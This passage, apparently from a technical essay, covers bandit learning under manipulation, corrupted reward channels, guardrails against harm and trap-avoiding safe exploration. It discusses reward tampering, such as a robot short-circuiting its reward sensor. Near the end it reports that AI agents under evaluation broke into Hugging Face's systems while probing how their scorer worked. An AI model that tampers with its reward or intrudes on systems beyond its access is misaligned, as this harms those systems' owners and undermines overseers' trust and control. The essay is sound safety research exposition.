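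Learning becomes possible again if the opponent remembers only recent pulls. Arora, Dekel and Tewari assume that each reward depends only on the current pull and the m pulls before it. They divide the game into blocks and have the learner pull the same arm throughout each block, then update once on the average reward. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent is responding only to that arm, so most of the average reflects the reward the arm gives when pulled repeatedly.

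With Exp3 as the learner, policy regret is at most about

(m + 1) · (7K ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

apart from smaller terms. For two arms and an opponent that remembers one pull, this is about 0.2 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.04 over a million. The learner does not need to know m to run the algorithm, but the guarantee gets worse as m grows.

### Manipulation that ordinary regret does not rule out

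The seller who lured buyers with free items profited from learners that had low ordinary regret. Low swap regret prevents much of this exploitation. Swap regret measures how much more the agent would have earned if, every time it pulled a given arm, it had instead pulled a substitute chosen for that arm in hindsight. Each arm can have a different substitute, or none.

With three arms, an agent can have a large loss of this kind but no ordinary regret. Suppose an agent pulls arm X for 500 rounds and arm Z for the next 500, earning 0.5 per round. Arm Y pays 1 per round in the first half and 0 in the second, and arms X and Z pay nothing in the half when the agent does not pull them. Always pulling Y would have earned 500, the same as the agent earned, so the agent has no ordinary regret. But if it had replaced every pull of X with a pull of Y and kept its pulls of Z, it would have earned 750.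 Its swap regret is therefore 250.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a player who tries to exploit a learner in a repeated game. If the learner has low swap regret, the player can earn essentially no more per round than the Stackelberg value, which is what the player could get by announcing a fixed strategy and letting the learner choose its best response. Changing the rewards over time, as a lure does, then has no advantage over an honest, constant offer.

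They also prove that low ordinary regret is enough when the learner has only two actions. Replacing every pull of arm 1 with arm 2 is the same as always pulling arm 2, so ordinary regret already covers it. The same holds for replacing arm 2 with arm 1, and the regret for exchanging both arms is the sum of these two regrets. The earlier lure on the greedy agent fits this result. It gave a total reward of 160 over 400 pulls of arm 1, or 0.4 per pull, the same as offering a steady 0.4 to match arm 2. The result does not cover the seller's example, because the buyer there also has to respond to the item's changing value.

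Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to turn any case where a learner has high swap regret into a game where a manipulator can exploit the learner, with extra winnings equal to half that regret. Learners can achieve low swap regret with moderate overhead by using Blum and Mansour's general method, which converts algorithms with low ordinary regret into ones that also have low swap regret.

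A manipulator can still influence the learner through real incentives. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) restates another of Deng, Schneider and Sivan's results, that a manipulator facing one learner with low regret can always get at least the Stackelberg value. In the interval bandit, someone who wants arm 1 pulled can keep its reward at 0.45 while arm 2's stays at 0.4. A learner with low swap regret will then choose arm 1 nearly all the time, so it is steered without losing any reward.

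### When someone alters the observed rewards

Corruption-robust bandit algorithms are meant for a stochastic bandit in which an attacker alters some of the rewards the learner sees. Lykouris and colleagues (2018) designed one whose regret guarantee worsens gradually as total tampering grows. This improves on ordinary learners, which can lose far more than the attacker removes, as in the earlier example with arms A and B.

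No algorithm can make tampering harmless. Suppose two arms give rewards of 0 or 1, averaging 0.6 for one arm and 0.4 for the other, and a coin toss decides which is which. An attacker randomly changes a third of the better arm's 1s to 0s, so both arms appear to average 0.4. No learner can then tell from its observations which arm is better, so on average half its pulls are of the worse one. On average over 500 rounds, the attacker removes 50 in rewards, and any learner loses at least that much compared with always pulling the better arm.

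If the attacker can keep doing this for the whole game, the learner never recovers. An agent with reliable information about the arms from another source would then do better by ignoring the rewards. The maximin agent in the interval bandit has such information, provided that the attacker cannot also alter the ranges.

### When following rewards is too risky

An agent can safely follow rewards if it can limit what it will lose before it has reason to stop. The agent with the loss budget can stop after a few pulls because it knows what arm 2 guarantees, whereas Exp3 needs thousands of rounds to learn arm 2's value. An agent without a known fallback may therefore have to ignore attractive rewards in a short game. An agent may also have to ignore them in a longer game if an opponent can permanently worsen the other arm in response to a pull, or can alter observed rewards without limit.

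Neither method protects against irreversible losses, even when the mechanism is not hostile. If arm 1 can give −1,000, the agent with a budget of 2 may lose 500 times its budget on a single pull. Exp3's bound grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards, so its bound for 10,000 rounds rises from 310 to about 310,000. Exp3 could incur about 300 such losses within that bound.

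## When resisting manipulation amounts to safety

An agent that ignores lures protects its own reward. Aryal and colleagues call maximin choice "safety-relevant" because it gives the agent a guaranteed minimum reward instead of a predicted average. But this guarantee protects other people only if harmful actions earn low reward, which depends on what the reward measures.

### Adversaries and safe exploration as separate problems

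*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists eight safety problems for reinforcement learning and presents small test environments for them. Two of the problems are robustness to adversaries and safe exploration, which means learning about an environment without taking catastrophic actions.

Each environment has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of robustness if the two functions are the same and one of specification if they differ. Robustness to adversaries and safe exploration are both robustness problems, so the agent is rewarded for the right thing and something else makes the task hard. Specification problems include harmful side effects and exploiting loopholes in the reward.

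Leike and colleagues point out that any reward-seeking agent has an incentive to become more robust, because it would then earn more reward, but has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward function. They therefore suggest that safety research should give specification problems higher priority. By this classification, being lured into low reward is a robustness problem, which a capable agent already has reason to solve.

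The friend-or-foe environment tests how an agent responds to adversaries. The agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose. In the white room, the location is random. The best strategy is to keep choosing the same box in the green room, choose unpredictably in the red room, and learn which box contains the reward more often in the white room.

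Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent in 2017, A2C and Rainbow, separately in each room. Both usually learned the best behaviour with the friend. With the foe, A2C, which learns probabilities for its actions, came close to the best possible result. Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move took it left or right, so the foe could not predict which box it would reach. This stopped working well when the training schedule reduced exploration to 1% of moves.

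The same algorithms did badly at safe exploration. In that test, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The environment provided their distance from the water, but neither algorithm had a way to use it as a safety limit. A2C could therefore handle an adversary almost perfectly and still be unsafe while it learned.

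### Mistaking a friend for a foe

An agent that treats every reward mechanism as hostile would do well in the red room and badly in the green one. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) describes both kinds of mechanism, and everything between them, with one number, β. A positive β means the mechanism helps the agent, a negative β means it works against the agent, and a β of 0 means it does not respond to what the agent does. The further β is from 0, the more strongly the mechanism reacts.

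In their two-armed bandit, exactly one arm gives a reward of 1 in each round. The mechanism knows the probabilities with which the agent chooses, but not the choice itself. If p is the agent's probability of pulling an arm and q is the mechanism's default probability of putting the reward there, then the actual probability that the reward is there is proportional to

q · e^(βp).

Ortega and Legg set q to 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. If the agent always pulls arm 2 and β is 1, the formula gives 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 for arm 2 and 0.4 for arm 1. The agent then finds the reward with probability 1.63/(1.63 + 0.4), or about 0.80. The table gives the expected reward per round for the four values of β they used.

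| Mechanism | β | Choosing by coin toss | Always pulling arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Hostile | −1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Very hostile | −2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A maximin agent that considers all four mechanisms possible would pull arm 2 about 55% of the time, which guarantees it about 0.505 per round. If the mechanism is friendly, this agent earns about 0.51, or 0.29 less than by always pulling arm 2. If the mechanism is indifferent, the agent loses only 0.09 by being equally cautious. The loss is larger with a friendly mechanism because such a mechanism can put the reward in the right place only if it can predict the agent.

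Ortega and Legg conclude that an agent that cannot distinguish finely between these attitudes will choose worse strategies than it could, even with a friend. They suggest that the agent might estimate β from experience, but this requires further assumptions, such as that the mechanism's attitude stays the same. If the attitude can change, an opponent could lure the agent by acting like a friend until the agent became predictable.

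### When the reward counts the harm

The argument from guaranteed reward to safety works best when the reward includes any harm the agent does. Suppose ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1, and causing harm subtracts 1,000. If h is the probability of harm in a round, the expected reward is at most 1 − 1,000h. An arm that guarantees an expected reward of 0.4 must therefore have

1 − 1,000h ≥ 0.4, or h ≤ 0.0006.

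So the agent causes harm in at most 6 rounds out of 10,000 on average, whatever the mechanism does within the ranges. This is a safety guarantee that a lure cannot weaken.

The strength of this safety guarantee depends on the penalty for harm. If harm subtracted only 2, the same guaranteed reward of 0.4 would allow a 30% chance of harm in every round. Even with the penalty of 1,000, a maximin agent accepts some risk of harm. Suppose one arm always gives 0.4 and never does harm, while another gives 1 but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm per round. The second arm has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent pulls it every time. Over 2,000 rounds, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is about 63%. This behavior is correct under the reward function, because the penalty sets how much reward is worth a given risk. Designers who consider that risk unacceptable need a larger penalty or a separate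 limit on harm.

### When the observed reward is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then reports the maximum reward, although the robot is doing nothing useful. The paper models such cases with a true reward and a corruption function, which determines the reward the agent observes instead. This model also covers software bugs, supervisor mistakes and hackers who alter rewards.

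A maximin agent has no protection here if its ranges describe observed rewards. The shower gives an observed reward of 1 every time, so the shower's lower expectation is 1 and the agent will stay there. The agent can't detect the problem from the observed rewards, because the high reward never drops as it would in a lure.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can solve the problem without some assumption about what the corruption can look like. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image that looks the same to the agent. Suppose arm 1 always shows a reward of 0.7 and arm 2 always shows 0.4. In one world, these are the true rewards. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 1 minus these numbers, 0.3 and 0.6, and the corruption turns them into 0.7 and 0.4.

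The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it pulls arm 1 in a fraction f of the rounds, its regret per round, measured in true reward against the better arm, is 0.3(1 − f) in the first world and 0.3f in the mirror world. At least one of these is 0.15 or more. The worst possible agent has a regret of 0.3, and a coin toss achieves 0.15, so learning from the rewards cannot improve on a coin toss in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues show more generally that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

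Applying maximin to the true reward does not avoid this result, because every arm has a lower expectation of 0 if any corruption is possible and the agent has no other information.

Limiting the corruption may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues consider environments where only a few states can be corrupt and high true rewards are common. They test two Bayesian agents, one that maximises observed reward and one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. The proof uses an environment where each action leads directly to its own state, like a bandit with one arm per state.

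With 100 arms, of which at most two are corrupt, the agent may settle on an arm whose true reward is 0.01 while the arm that looks worst has a true reward of 1. Its regret is then 0.99 per round in the long run. The agent that tries to infer the true reward can do as badly as the one that doesn't, because it can't tell from its observations which arms are corrupt.

### Checking rewards from elsewhere

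Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward without being in that state. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Under bandit feedback, the agent learns about an arm's reward only by pulling that arm, so a corrupt arm can return an inflated reward and the agent has no other evidence to check it against.

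Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them gives corrupt information. If each state gives information only about its own reward, and the agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If each state gives information about both rewards, and the agent observes in both states that the first reward is 0 and the second is 1, it can be certain of these values, because they could only be wrong if both states were corrupt.

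If at most m states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2m states and taking the majority answer. One observation from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where the agent was built, is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such feedback can learn the true reward function if it can reach all the states it needs to visit. The average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward then shrinks towards zero.

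The proof assumes that the errors come from the agent's senses in particular places. If a person is mistaken about showers, asking them from several rooms does not help.

When such checks are unavailable, the agent can still avoid relying entirely on the highest reward. Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from all the states with observed rewards above a threshold and then stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 states and at most one is corrupt. The recommended threshold is 1 − √(1/1,000), or about 0.968. If high rewards are common enough, at least 32 states exceed it, so the agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt one. Its average regret is then at most about 0.06 per round, compared with nearly 1 for the Bayesian agents in their worst case.

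Epsilon-greedy does not offer the same protection, because apart from its random moves it still goes to the state with the highest observed reward. Quantilisation needs many good alternatives. With two arms, one of which may be corrupt, the same formula gives a regret bound of about 0.91, which is almost no protection. But quantilisation supports a modified version of the argument for ignoring lures. When many arms give high rewards and few are corrupt, an agent has a reason not to pursue the highest reward, although it still uses the rewards to narrow its options.

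### When the harm falls on someone else

A reward can be accurate and still leave out harm. Suppose a delivery company's program chooses one of two routes each day, and its reward is the share of parcels that arrive on time. The company knows the range for each route, but the program receives no information about injuries.

| Route | Lowest expected reward | Highest expected reward | Chance of injuring someone per day |
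|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| School street | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 in 1,000 |

The maximin agent takes the school street every day because the street's lowest expected reward is higher than the motorway's. Over 1,000 days it injures one person on average. If traffic is light and the motorway has an average reward of 0.8, an agent that learns from rewards would move to the motorway and injure no one. In heavy traffic, the learner would also prefer the school street. Following rewards is therefore not a safety measure either, because the rewards contain no information about the injuries.

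Including the injuries in the reward could fix this. If each injury subtracts c, the school street's lowest expected reward becomes 0.6 − 0.001c. When c is more than 300, this is below 0.3, and the maximin agent chooses the motorway.

But a supervisor who notices the injuries might try to correct the agent by raising its rewards on the motorway. A learner would respond if the increase were large enough. The maximin agent treats the increase like a lure and keeps driving past the school until someone changes its ranges. An agent that ignores attractive rewards from an opponent also ignores them from a supervisor trying to prevent harm.

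Leike and colleagues tested a simple case of harm that the reward did not penalise. The agent had to reach a goal, and the shortest path pushed a box into a corner, where it got stuck. A slightly longer path left the box movable. The reward depended only on reaching the goal quickly, while a hidden performance function also penalised getting the box stuck. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to earn high reward while ignoring whether the box got stuck. No adversary was involved, so resisting adversaries would not have helped.

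### A bandit where high reward is the danger

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built a bandit that explodes and ends the game if the reward in any round exceeds a threshold. They intend it to represent situations where what a user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

The bandit has ten arms, and each arm has ten features, each either present or absent. The agent can see the features but does not know which ones add to the reward. Each relevant feature adds 1 to an arm's average reward, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold for an explosion is about equal to the best arm's average reward in a typical game.

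An arm whose average is exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of exploding on each pull. An arm whose average is 2 below the threshold has about a 2.3% chance per pull, or 44% over a full game of 25 rounds. A maximin agent picks the arm with the best guaranteed reward. If its ranges for the arms are equally wide, that is the arm with the highest average, which is also the arm most likely to explode.

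Bengio and colleagues' agent chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards. Before the agent pulls an arm, a separate program called a guardrail estimates the chance of an explosion and rejects the arm if the estimate is above a limit. If the guardrail rejects every arm, the game ends.

One guardrail averages the chance of harm over all hypotheses about which features matter, weighted by their current probabilities. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest chance of harm under any hypothesis that is still plausible. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and counts one as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.

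For example, suppose the limit on an arm's chance of exploding is 10%, and three hypotheses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put that chance at 1%, 2% and 50% respectively. The weighted average is 6.2%, so the averaging guardrail allows the arm. With α at 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps all three hypotheses, estimates the chance at 50% and rejects the arm. With α at 0.2, it drops the third hypothesis, estimates the chance at 2% and allows the arm.

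Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the true hypothesis probably stays in the plausible set throughout, so the guardrail does not underestimate the danger. For a 95% guarantee in this bandit, α has to be below 0.05 divided by the 1,024 possible combinations of features, or about 0.00005. They compared the guardrails over 10,000 games:

- With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but also little reward.
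- With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the danger.
- With α in between, it performed about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.
- The averaging guardrail had no explosions when the limit was low, but many when it was higher.

Even a guardrail given the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per pull, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds compounds to a 93% risk over the game.

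The cautious guardrail uses the same kind of worst-case reasoning as the maximin agent, but applies it to the chance of harm instead of the reward. This lets it reject an arm because the arm's reward is high. To do so it needs information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to get that information outside a simple model. They also find that when the guardrail is cautious enough for the guarantee to hold, the agent can do very little.

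Information about harm can be corrupted too. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypothesis that the data show when harm occurs with the hypothesis that they show when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both hypotheses fit any amount of data equally well. If an agent tampers with the records, the wrong one starts to fit better. The cautious guardrail might still prevent the first attempt, because with a small α it keeps both hypotheses, and the correct one could count tampering as harm.

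In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the program that scored them worked. The incident is not evidence about bandit agents, which can only pull arms and so cannot investigate or attack the source of their rewards. Outside the bandit setting, an agent that nobody can manipulate may still do harm while trying to find out how its rewards are decided.

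## Traps and the link to safe exploration

The argument for ignoring rewards depends on some actions causing harm that happens too fast for the agent to react to and that the agent cannot repair afterwards. The interval bandit has no such actions. These actions are called traps, and safe exploration is the problem of avoiding them while learning.

### What counts as a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent gets a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it gets 0 from then on, whatever it does. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. If an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in takes a with probability p in the first round, its expected regret over T rounds is at least about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. The larger of these is at least T/2, so no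 algorithm can keep regret low in both.

An ordinary bandit learner would try both actions and keep the better one, but here a single try can determine all of the agent's later rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's adversary set the same kind of trap by making every later reward 0 if the learner's first pull was one particular action.

Kosoy's general definition compares the best long-run outcome before an action with the best one after it. Let V⁰(s) be the highest average reward that an agent in state s can achieve over an unlimited future, and let Q⁰(s, a) be the highest it can still achieve after taking action a. The action is a trap if

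Q⁰(s, a) < V⁰(s).

In the example, V⁰ is 1 at the start and Q⁰ is 0 for the fatal action. An action that reduces reward by 1,000 once and changes nothing else is not a trap in this strict sense, because a single loss does not affect an average over an unlimited future. But an agent with only 100 rounds and rewards of at most 1 cannot recover the 1,000. Whether harm is irreversible can therefore depend on how much time the agent has left.

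Liaw and Plaut describe two ways to model safe exploration. One adds a constraint to the reward, like the limit on the chance of an explosion in Bengio and colleagues' bandit. The other makes reward the only objective and represents catastrophes as enormous negative rewards or as states the agent cannot escape. Either way, the agent has to find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them.

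### Why regret bounds assume recoverable mistakes

Most algorithms with a proven regret bound try every option often enough to learn its value. The proof bounds the number of bad tries and multiplies it by the largest loss a single try can cause. UCB1, for example, rarely pulls an inferior arm, so its total loss is small if each such pull loses 0.2. If one pull can lose any amount, limiting the number of pulls doesn't limit the total loss.

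In a bandit, mistakes are recoverable as long as rewards are bounded. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that every class of ordinary bandits with bounded losses is learnable, meaning that some family of policies brings average regret to zero on all of them as the agent's horizon grows. No such theorem holds once actions can change what is available later.

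*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) lists the usual ways around the problem of traps. Some theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so a robot that falls into the water can always climb out. Others assume that the agent is returned to the start at regular intervals. A less obvious approach compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state, so an agent in a trap where its actions make no difference counts as performing perfectly.

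Kosoy points out that algorithms with this forgiving kind of low regret eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work in a sufficiently general class of environments. That is acceptable in a simulation that can be restarted, but not for a surgical robot or a spaceship. Even theorems that exclude traps usually contain a term for the loss from a repairable mistake, and the guarantee gets worse as that loss grows.

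Liaw and Plaut study a bandit whose rewards have no lower limit. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or does nothing, which gives a reward of 0. Suppose acting gives 1 − Ld, where d measures how far the situation is from familiar ones and L is a positive constant. Acting is worthwhile when d is small. But if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average of d infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every arm once do this. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee low regret.

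Worst-case reasoning alone does not solve the problem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes traps as an open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, neither of which has a good account of what an agent should do when its environment may contain a trap.

### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a learner cannot avoid danger forever if it must cope with any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The environment can depend on everything that has happened so far, and it never resets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is its discounted average future reward.

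An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the gap only has to shrink to zero on average over time. An agent can fall into a trap and still meet either standard, because the best achievable value is measured from the agent's current situation.

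The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value does not repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent never finds a way to get nearly maximal reward for the rest of its effective future. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The theorem also requires the dangerous event to be "accessible infinitely often", which means that the agent repeatedly reaches some recognisable kind of situation in which following a fixed plan for k steps would cause the event with a probability above some positive number ε.

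Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer destroy itself. For weakly optimal agents, the event happens or becomes inaccessible in a lasting share of situations.

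The proof shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. For a single button, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent presses the button n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Consider another environment that is identical up to the next press, but in which that press brings a reward of 1 in every later round.
3. The agent never makes that press, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
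4. In the second environment, the best achievable value is 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
5. The gap therefore never closes, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

So the agent must keep pressing. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying it, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses, a 0.7% chance of surviving 500, and a 0% chance of surviving forever.

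The possibility of a reward it has never seen is enough to make the agent press the button, even though there is no opponent and nobody has offered it anything. An agent with this guarantee will pursue such a reward if it cannot rule out an environment where the reward exists, so a hostile reward mechanism could at most make the harm happen sooner. The event in the theorem can also be an injury to someone else, whether or not the rewards record it.

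The theorem shows that an agent can't be both eventually optimal in every computable environment and permanently safe in one where destruction remains possible. It doesn't determine when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to agents that give up the guarantee of eventual optimality. The maximin agent in the interval bandit gives up that guarantee because it never pulls arm 1, even when that arm is better. It loses reward by refusing to explore, but any agent must refuse some exploration to stay safe among recurring dangers. Cohen and colleagues' survey of safe exploration methods includes a form of maximin, which chooses the plan with the highest minimum expected reward over a confidence interval for how the environment behaves.

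*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) reaches a similarly negative result for a different goal. It treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. In general, any algorithm that does not constantly consult a mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

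A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward can also stop exploring. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one action always gives 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent's prior gives a probability of one half that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start and going back to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the second action again at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that this action will ever give 1 is then only 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent chooses the first action. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. But when the agent stops depends on its prior, and it may stop too late in a dangerous environment.

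### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues test this dependence on the prior in their trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Each run takes place in either a safe world, where the arms do nothing else, or a risky one, where the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000 on each pull. In a risky world, the agent should therefore avoid the 0.7 arm, even though it looks better.

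All the agents start with even odds on which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability, either 99% or 1%, that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent instead treats safe and risky worlds as two possibilities with no probabilities attached. Some of the Bayesian agents are greedy, meaning they pick the arm with the higher expected reward, and the others use Thompson sampling.

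The table shows the share of runs with a catastrophe and the expected regret at the end of a run, measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world. The last column converts the median regret into a number of pulls of the wrong arm, which is the trap in a risky world and the lower-reward arm in a safe one.

| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Wrong pulls in the median run |
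|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 | 1 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, 99% prior | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 | 1 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 | 63.5 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, 99% prior | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 3 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, 1% prior | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 62 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 | 99 |
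| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 1% risky | Thompson sampling, 1% prior | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 4 |

We can calculate the length of the runs and the chance of a catastrophe from the regrets. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 40 at the 95th percentile equals 100 such losses, so a run lasts 100 rounds. In a risky world, the largest regret in the table is 960, or 9.6 per round. If c is the chance of a catastrophe per pull, the trap arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 1,000c, which is 1,000c − 0.4 worse than the other arm. Setting this difference equal to 9.6 gives c = 0.01, or 1%.

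The catastrophe rates are consistent with this. An agent that pulled the trap arm in all 100 rounds would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the misled greedy agent's 65%. The greedy agent's median run contains only about 64 trap pulls because it abandons the trap arm after a reward of −1,000 proves that the world is risky, but that reward is itself the catastrophe.

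The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most of this harm by learning from rewards, not by ignoring them. Let q be its probability that a given arm is the one that pays 0.7. In a risky world, that arm has an expected reward of

0.3(1 − q) − 9.3q = 0.3 − 9.6q.

This is always the worst case, so the agent prefers the arm with the lower q. At first q is 0.5 for both arms, so it picks one at random. If that arm gives a reward, its q rises to 0.7 and the agent moves to the other arm, because it treats a reward as a sign of the trap.

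Some trap pulls are unavoidable while the agent works out which arm is which, and those pulls account for its 4% catastrophe rate.

### When caution pays

In mostly safe worlds, the same behaviour gives up much of the available reward. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means it took the worse arm 99 times in 100. It collected a total reward of about 30 per run when it could have collected 70. The greedy Bayesian agent's median regret was only 0.4.

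The medians leave out the catastrophes that the greedy Bayesian agent had in 1.5% of these runs. Each was a loss of 1,000, which averages to 15 per run, still much less than the infra-Bayesian agent gave up. Over 1,000 runs with the same 1% share of risky worlds, a bold agent that leaves after its first catastrophe would have about six catastrophes on average and lose roughly 6,300 in total. The cautious agent would lose about 39,600 by taking the worse arm in the 990 safe worlds.

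Suppose an agent knows which arm pays more and has to choose one for the whole run. If r is the chance that the world is risky, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10r per round and the other is worth 0.3. They are equal when

0.7 − 10r = 0.3, which gives r = 0.04.

Caution loses 40 in a safe world, and always choosing the trap arm loses 960 in a risky one, so caution has the lower expected loss once the chance of a risky world exceeds 4%.

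The threshold also depends on the penalty. If the penalty for a catastrophe were 100,000 instead of 1,000, caution would be worthwhile whenever the risk exceeded 0.04%. Designers who think the infra-Bayesian agent was right to take the worse arm in worlds that were 99% safe are in effect saying that −1,000 understates the harm.

The agent with the lowest worst-case regret would behave almost the same way here. It would pull the higher-reward arm in 4% of rounds, for an expected regret of 38.4 in either world, compared with at most 40 for an agent that never pulls it. In the interval bandit, minimising worst-case regret meant pulling arm 1 in three eighths of the rounds. When the catastrophe is large enough, minimising worst-case regret and maximising the guaranteed minimum lead to nearly the same policy.

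An agent that can switch arms has somewhat less reason for caution. Suppose it pulls the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe, then switches to the other arm. In a risky world, it pulls the trap arm an average of 63 times in 100 rounds, and its expected regret is about 609. Caution then gives lower expected regret when r is above about 6%.

The length of the game makes a much larger difference. Over 10,000 rounds, the bold agent's expected regret in a risky world is only about 960, since it pulls the trap arm an average of 100 times before the first catastrophe and then leaves. The cautious agent's regret in a safe world grows to 4,000. Caution now gives lower expected regret only if the chance of a risky world is above about 81%. By Kosoy's strict definition, the trap bandit has no trap when the game is long enough. Its −1,000 stands in for permanent harm only when the agent has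 just 100 rounds. A longer game would not make up for a death or a destroyed machine.

### A bad rule or a bad prior

The agents with the 4% and 65% rates both maximise expected reward by the same greedy rule and differ only in their priors. The jump from 4% to 65% therefore shows the harm that one very bad prior can do, and is not strong evidence against maximising expected reward.

For a greedy Bayesian agent that gives a risky world probability r, an arm with probability q of being the better-paying one is worth

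0.3 + q(0.4 − 10r).

If r is above 4%, the bracket is negative and the agent prefers the arm less likely to give a high reward, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. An agent that knows nothing about the danger might set r to 50%, and it would start out just as cautious. The catastrophes required a prior of 1% in worlds that were 99% risky, which gets the odds wrong by a factor of nearly 10,000. Aryal and colleagues call this prior severely misspecified.

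People make such errors, especially about disasters that have not happened yet. A designer who has seen many uneventful runs in safe worlds could easily settle on 1%, and the agent would discover the mistake only through a catastrophe. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need this estimate.

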